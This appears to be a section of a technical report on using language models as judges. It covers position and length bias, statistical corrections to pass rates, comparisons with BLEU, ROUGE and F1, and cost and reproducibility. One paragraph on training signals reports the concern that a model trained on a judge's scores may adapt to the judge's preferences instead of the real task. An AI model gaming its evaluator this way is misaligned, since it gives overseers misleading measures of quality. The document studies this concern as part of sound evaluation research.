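JudgeLM's developers trained it on pairs of answers in both orders to reduce position bias. General-purpose models have the same bias, to very different degrees. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that swapping the order of two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

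Some newer judges are hardly better. Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, after making the summaries about equally long. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's, the lowest and highest rates of the four. The judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first in the prompt and the second when it came last. A judge's apparent preference for the first answer can therefore result from the prompt's layout.

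*BayesJudge (2026)* compared judges on SummEval, one of G-Eval's test sets. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that depended on the order of the two summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 order-dependent verdicts and had a much weaker preference for the second position.

Larger models and reasoning models usually show less position bias. Norman and colleagues measured this bias as the distance between the first answer's share of wins and one half. It was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. They had predicted a bias below 5 points for three reasoning models, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's was that low, at 3.8. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models (2026)* describes reasoning models as almost immune, but its experiments covered multiple-choice questions and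 finding information in several documents, not judging.

The order of the options can also sway a judge that is able to identify the better one. *Tampered ML (2026)* asked models to choose between a research design and a version with a planted flaw, presented in both orders. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for that choice identified the flaw 92% of the time.

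Zheng and colleagues counted a pair as a tie when the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. This loses little information, because judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) were right on 47% to 51% of such pairs, about the rate expected by chance. They were right on 60% to 69% of the others.

Zarei and colleagues let the judge call two summaries equal and had it reflect on each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes cut disagreement between its verdicts in the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%. Part of the gain comes from pairs that the judge called equal both times, which is consistent but doesn't help to choose a summary.

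### Length

In Zarei and colleagues' first test, before they made the lengths equal, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. Asking the models for a set length wasn't enough, since between 7% and 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of the target. The team therefore had a program count the words and send each draft back until it fitted. The longer summary then won 57% of the time.

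The 17-point drop could reflect coverage as well as bias, because a longer summary can include more of the article. Length seems unlikely to explain the remaining 57%, since the average difference between winner and loser was now only about one word. The longer summaries may have been better in some other way.

Ansari and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical answers. Answers twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher, after accounting for question, judge, author and position. They didn't change the length of any answer themselves, so longer answers may have ranked higher because the extra words were useful to a doctor.

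Using several judges doesn't remove a bias they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models (2026)* had language models and people rate how wordy some answers were. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual length, compared with 0.44 for the people's. A panel of such judges would mostly measure length, even if its members agreed closely.

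### Correcting a pass rate

If a developer only needs to know what share of a chatbot's answers are right, it is possible to correct the total without fixing any single verdict. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing. It needs the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity q₀, the share of wrong answers that it fails. If θ is the true share of right answers, the judge passes

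$$p = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

of all answers. Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 1,000 answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. Then

$$\theta = \frac{0.80 + 0.60 - 1}{0.60 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

One can check this by counting. The judge passes 691 of the 727 right answers and 109 of the 273 wrong ones, 800 in total. The raw rate can also be too low. With these error rates, that would happen for a chatbot that is right more than 89% of the time, because the judge would wrongly reject more answers than it wrongly passed.

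In practice, people have to label some answers to estimate the error rates. With m₁ right and m₀ wrong answers in the labelled sample and n answers in the test, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

If people label 200 answers and find 146 right and 54 wrong, the standard error of the corrected pass rate is 4.7 points, and its 95% interval runs from about 64% to 82%. The raw pass rate has a much narrower interval, from 77.5% to 82.5%, but that interval doesn't contain the true value.

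### Prediction-powered inference

ARES corrects its averages with another method, prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need the two error rates. People label a random sample of the answers, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its average on the full test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation (2026)* writes this for pass-or-fail verdicts as

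$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

where Ŷ is the judge's verdict on a labelled answer and Y the human one, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose the judge passes 160 of the 200 labelled answers and people pass 146. The judge is too generous by 14 answers, or 7 points, so the corrected rate is 80% − 7% = 73%. The same subtraction works for scores from 1 to 5.

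The gain depends on how accurate the judge is. Say the judge wrongly passed 22 of the 200 answers and wrongly failed 8, which fits the error rates above. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of 3.0 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 3.1, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts add almost nothing. A refined version called PPI++ gives an unreliable judge less weight. Here it would lower the standard error to about 2.6 points, roughly as much as 85 extra human labels would.

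Current judges still need a lot of correction. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference? (2026)* uses GPT-5.2's verdicts in this kind of estimate, and the model matched human preferences in 68.34% of chatbot comparisons.

### Comparing two chatbots

Labelling a new sample for every chatbot is expensive. Lee and colleagues show that the judge's errors can be measured once and reused in their formula, even if one chatbot is right more often than the other, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. Self-preference breaks that condition, because a judge that favours a chatbot will pass more of its wrong answers.

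Suppose chatbots A and B are both right 72.7% of the time, and the judge is related to A. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both chatbots, but its specificity is 0.60 on A's answers and 0.80 on B's. The gaps in the table are calculated before rounding.

| Estimate | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0 |
| Raw pass rate | 80.0% | 74.5% | 5.5 |
| Error-rate formula, sample from A only | 72.7% | 62.8% | 9.9 |
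| Prediction-powered inference, sample from A only | 72.7% | 67.3% | 5.5 |
| Either method, separate samples | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0 |

With a shared sample, prediction-powered inference subtracts the same 7.3 points from both chatbots' scores, so it does not change the false gap between them. The error-rate formula widens the gap because it divides it by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.55 here. Using a separate sample for each chatbot removes the false gap on average, but people then have to label answers from both.

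*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this happens with real models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the difference estimated with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
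| Error-rate formula, shared sample | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate formula, separate samples | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, and even its interval did not contain the true difference. The judge was too poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 when a judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting this figure for each system and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between systems.

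Gemma 4 31B, a judge from Gemma 3's own family, also put Gemma 3 behind, by 11.5 points, so family preference wasn't the cause. A judge's error rates can therefore differ between two systems even when it has no obvious reason to favour either, and choosing a judge from a third family is not enough to make a shared sample safe.

### Scores as a training signal

A biased score does more damage if developers train a model to raise it. Liu and colleagues warned in 2023 that if developers used G-Eval's scores as a reward, language models might reinforce themselves and adapt to the judge's criteria instead of the task's real requirements.

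Li and colleagues came close to testing this in an experiment. They trained Mistral-7B on human-written examples, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 choose between pairs of answers and trained one copy of the model on each judge's choices. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for training directly on text the judges wrote. If both judges were equally biased, a score of 5.2% would mean that each preferred the copy trained on its choices in 52.6% of comparisons.

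The effect is small and comes from one pair of judges and one student model, but it is in the direction that Liu and colleagues predicted. The experiment had no human ratings of the trained models, so it can't show whether they improved by any standard other than a judge's.

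## Have these judges replaced BLEU, ROUGE and F1?

Published studies mostly use judges alongside the old metrics rather than instead of them. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to read 14,171 papers from four conferences, then analysed the 3,334 on open-ended text generation. Less than 1% of those published before 2023 used a judge, compared with 46% of those published in 2025. About 95% reported automatic metrics of some kind, so at least 41% of the 2025 papers must have used both.

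Over the same period, the share of papers with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Judges may not be the cause, since papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one, after accounting for year, task and conference.

However, only 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge (37%) reported checking it against people. Yang and colleagues' abstract gives a figure of under 8% because it counts all 3,334 papers, most of which didn't use a judge.

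### Translation

BLEU has kept its place best in machine translation. It is still the most common metric in papers that deal only with translation, appearing in 87.4% of them. COMET, a model trained on human ratings of translations, has been the second most common since 2022. Judges hardly appear in these papers before 2025.

The yearly WMT conference tests which of these metrics are reliable. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared old metrics, trained metrics and general models with human ratings. The table gives averages over 14 language pairs. chrF works like BLEU but counts runs of characters instead of words. TASER is a prompted judge that uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

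| Method | Sees a reference translation? | Whole systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| TASER | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |

The score for whole systems is called soft pairwise accuracy. For every pair of translation systems, a significance test gives one p-value from the human ratings (p_h) and another from the metric's scores (p_m). The result is the average of

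$$1 - |p_h - p_m|$$

over all pairs, so a metric does well if it is confident about the same differences as people are. The score for single passages is the share of pairs of translations of the same text that the metric orders as people did. If people rated two translations equal, the metric has to call them equal too.

GPT-4.1 ranked systems best, although it saw no reference translation. On single passages, BLEU and chrF did better than any of the 12 general models that the organisers prompted. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and say it needs more analysis. They mention that the texts were longer and harder than in earlier years and covered more languages.

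The missing references probably explain much of the gap with BLEU. With a reference, TASER's score on single passages rose from 0.499 to 0.549, slightly above BLEU's. Comparing BLEU with a judge that has no reference therefore tests both the scoring method and the effect of having a reference.

Ties may be another reason. One control metric in the test reads only the source text, so it should give all translations of that text the same score. It was right on 19.3% of pairs, which suggests that people rated about 19% of pairs equal. Random guessing that never predicted a tie would then be right on about 40%. Claude 4 was right on only 35.2%, even though it ranked whole systems very well. It probably gave many translations the same score, which is the problem that G-Eval's weighting addresses.

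BLEU's accuracy depends on the quality of its reference translation. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where people ranked the reference above every machine translation with pairs where they ranked it in the middle. BLEU's score for evaluating whole systems was 0.151 lower on the pairs with weaker references, while GPT-4.1's was only 0.030 lower. Several small models did much better on the pairs with weaker references. Lavie and colleagues expected this from judges that don't use references, but the languages also differed. The group with good references included translation into Estonian and Icelandic, while the group with weaker references consisted of translation into Russian, Chinese and German, which small models probably know better.

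Word counting also misses some very bad translations. Several systems wrote Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could detect translations that people scored below 10 out of 100, using the best possible threshold. For Serbian, BLEU had an F1 of 18% on this test, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 86% for a second human annotator.

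Developers now tune translation systems to score well on COMET and similar metrics, which makes those metrics less reliable for judging the same systems. BLEU has one advantage here because it is out of fashion. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems that developers might have tuned this way, COMET-22's score for judging whole systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's barely changed, from 0.770 to 0.769.

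The WMT organisers still base the official ranking on human evaluation rather than on any metric. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) released an automatic ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* to help participants write their papers. They warned that it might favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose among them, and said that the official human ranking would supersede it.

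Researchers who rely on BLEU often read too much into small differences, and many treat 0.5 points (on its scale from 0 to 100) as meaningful. In the WMT25 data, a system needed a lead of 3.0 BLEU points for 80% confidence that human ratings would not significantly contradict the ranking. For GPT-4.1, which also scored from 0 to 100, the lead had to be 6.1 points. The larger threshold doesn't mean GPT-4.1 is less reliable, because the two methods spread their scores differently.

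The organisers of the WMT26 contest (2026) planned to keep the old metrics, running BLEU, chrF, BERTScore and COMET-22 alongside GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and two open models. They also planned to replace most human-written references with machine translations that people had edited or software had selected. These are cheaper, but they might bias BLEU in a new way, because a system's translation will share more words with a reference that started as its own output or that of a similar system.

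### Summaries

ROUGE and BERTScore are still the leading automatic metrics in summarisation papers. The human evaluations in these papers now focus less on fluency and more on omissions and factual accuracy. ROUGE can reveal some omissions, but it is a poor check on accuracy.

Papers often don't say what they use a metric for. In a sample of 50 papers from all the tasks in the survey, only 21% to 36% of mentions of a metric included the quality it was supposed to measure. A paper may report ROUGE because earlier papers did, which allows comparison with their results but gives little evidence of whether a summary is good.

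Judges can score named qualities such as coherence and fluency, but they don't necessarily score them well. Yang and colleagues collected results from 70 papers that compared judges with people. The median correlation was moderately high for overall quality, but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, with large differences between papers. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping ROUGE as a secondary measure and checking a judge against people separately for each quality.

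### When is an answer the same answer?

Papers on question answering rely heavily on exact match, the strictest of the old measures. Exact match and token F1 are both poor at detecting whether a differently worded answer means the same as the reference, a problem called answer equivalence.

*Judging the Judges* (2024) includes rules for human markers. An answer less specific than the reference is wrong, but extra information is acceptable if it is true. Politeness and padding don't matter. The table shows the results of applying these rules and token F1 to four answers when the reference is "December 20". The last answer is an added example.

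| Answer | Human marking | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | Wrong | 0 | 0.67 |
| December 20, in Paris | Right | 0 | 0.67 |
| Thanks for asking this question! The correct answer is: December 20 | Right | 0 | 0.33 |
| December 21 | Wrong | 0 | 0.50 |

"December" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, while "December 20, in Paris" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so both answers score 0.67. The polite answer contains the full date, but its eight extra words reduce its precision to 2/10. It therefore scores lower than the wrong date, so no F1 threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones here.

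In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) compared a string-matching program with human marking on questions from NQ-open, a dataset of real search queries. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, scored nearly 60 percentage points higher when people marked its answers. More than half of the program's errors involved answers that meant the same as the reference. Kamalloo and colleagues also tested automatic judges, but these often missed invented claims in long answers, so they were not a solution there.

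Newer judges are better at this, but the gain depends on the type of answer and was small for the short list items in ListQA. A developer whose system returns names and dates might reasonably keep the old metric and send only the mismatches to a judge. That would catch correct answers worded differently from the reference, but not wrong answers that overlap with it.

### Questions that the judge can't answer

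A common replacement for F1 still compares the answer with a reference, but by meaning rather than word overlap. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), each judge receives the question, the chatbot's answer and the reference, then replies "true" or "false" with an explanation. Several judges vote on the final verdict.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Labels* why reference answers are still useful. They collected human verdicts on whether more than 1,200 language-model answers were correct, including answers to a new set of difficult questions. Language-model judges graded answers much better when they could answer the question themselves.

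An overall agreement figure can hide this. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of the questions in a test and grades 95% of those answers correctly. On the remaining questions, it grades only 60% correctly. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.88$$

which looks good, although the judge is little better than a coin toss on the hard questions. Those are often the questions that a developer most wants to test, because a new model that improves on the judge will do so there.

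Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct reference answer written by a person. In one of their comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B with better references agreed with people more closely than the much stronger GPT-4o did with references written by a language model. Prometheus also lost more accuracy without its reference answer than without its rubric. The need for human-written references limits the savings from judges, since someone who knows the subject still has to answer the hardest questions.

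### Cost and repeatability

BLEU, ROUGE and F1 cost almost nothing to run on an ordinary computer once the references exist. Language-model judges used to be expensive. In 2023, Kim and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4 to grade four variants of a model, each in four sizes, on 1,000 test items would cost over $2,000, or about 13 cents for each of the 16,000 answers.

A large evaluation now costs much less per answer. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a judge for WMT26 that uses GPT-5.4 without reasoning. It scores up to 20 passages per request and gives no explanations, which keeps token use down. Scoring the official test data took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. At GPT-4's 2023 prices of $30 and $60 per million, this would have cost about $2,700. At round prices of $2 and $10, chosen here for illustration, it would cost about $240. A judge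 that reasons before every score would produce far more output and so cost more.

Price is therefore a weaker argument against commercial judges than it was, but reproducibility is still a strong one. BLEU gives the same score every time if everyone uses the same settings. Even this took some effort, because the score changes with how a text is split into words. Lavie and colleagues ran BLEU with a standard program and published a line of settings, including the version number and the method of splitting text into words, so anyone can recompute the scores years later.

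A commercial judge may not stay available. G-Eval's GPT-3.5 results came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI shut down in January 2024, less than a year after the first version of the G-Eval paper. Nobody can now use that judge to score a new summary and compare the result with the published ones. Saved replies, such as the GPT-4 ones that Liu and colleagues released, help only partly because they don't cover texts outside the original test.

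Replacing the model behind the same name or prompt can also change the results, as it did when Huang and colleagues ran a later version of GPT-4 on JudgeLM's test. A team tracking its chatbot's scores over several years would have to rescore the old answers whenever the judge changes, or it couldn't tell whether higher scores came from a better chatbot or a different judge.

| | BLEU, ROUGE and F1 | Judge with open weights | Commercial judge |
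|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Required | Optional for most, but often helpful | Optional, but often helpful |
| Running cost | Almost none | Own or rented graphics processors | A price per token |
| Same score on a second run | Yes, with the same settings | Usually, with fixed settings and no random sampling | Not guaranteed |
| Usable after the maker withdraws it | Yes | Yes, from a saved copy | No |

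Open models now offer a reasonable compromise, at least in translation. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to score a translation, mark its errors and correct it in a single reply. The models' rankings of whole translation systems agreed with human ratings better than those of traditional neural metrics and fine-tuned models did. The organisers' report on the evaluation contest at *WMT26* in October 2026 is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". A saved copy of such a model remains usable even if its developer withdraws it.

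### Combining old metrics with new judges

A developer doesn't have to choose between the two approaches. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, built a program that combines them, using fewer than 100 human ratings. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the task description and some rated examples, and writes 17 new judges. Most of them score a single criterion or follow a rubric.
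2. A search step picks the 30 most promising candidates from these judges and a bank of 48 existing metrics.
3. A regression compares the candidates' scores with the human ratings and keeps the five with the largest weights. After refitting, the program drops any generated judge with a negative weight.
4. The program writes a report that shows the weights and how well the result agrees with people.

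The regression is partial least squares, which suits cases with many metrics and few ratings. With all scores on the same scale, the version used here gives metric i a weight of

$$w_i = \frac{r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j r_j^2}}$$

where r_i is its correlation with the human ratings. Two metrics with correlations of 0.4 and 0.3 get weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Each weight depends mainly on that metric's own correlation, so the method is fairly stable with few ratings. The drawback is that two metrics that measure almost the same thing both get full weight, and the combined score counts that quality twice.

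Ryan and colleagues tested generated judges and existing metrics, separately and together. The table gives Kendall's τ with human ratings on their development data, with Qwen3-32B as the judge model.

| Task | Items in dataset | Existing metrics | Generated judges | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 360 | 0.238 | 0.276 | 0.275 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies | 20,324 | 0.376 | 0.308 | 0.387 |
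| Product descriptions | 100 | 0.389 | 0.503 | 0.474 |
| Code suggestions | 5,204 | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.152 |
| Travel plans | 72 | 0.258 | 0.433 | 0.329 |

Existing metrics did better than generated judges on the two largest datasets but worse on the other three. On the travel plans, adding existing metrics to the judges lowered τ by 0.104. Ryan and colleagues suspect that with only 37 training examples, some unsuitable metrics matched the ratings by chance and got too much weight. The program therefore uses only generated judges when it has fewer than 80 rated examples, which is about where performance levelled off.

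We can learn little about BLEU and ROUGE from these results, because both need reference answers and only the sentence-simplification task has them. The other four tasks could use only the 19 metrics in the bank that don't need references. On sentence simplification, the generated judges alone did as well as the combination.

The gain over an ordinary judge is also less certain than the paper suggests. Ryan and colleagues write that AutoMetrics beats all the alternatives on all five tasks. It had the highest score on each with Qwen3-32B, but with GPT-4o-mini its τ on the travel plans was −0.034, compared with 0.199 for a judge that was given only the original instructions for human raters. The paper's headline gain is 33.4%, on product descriptions. Its results for Qwen3-32B give 40% (0.382 compared with 0.272), but the ordinary judge's score had a margin of error of 0.13, so the true gain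 could be much smaller or larger.

Changing models is also a problem for AutoMetrics. Ryan and colleagues found that their evaluators became less accurate when built with one model and run with another, and they advise repeating the whole procedure for each new model. A developer who does this has to keep the human ratings, because they are the only part of the evaluator that carries over.
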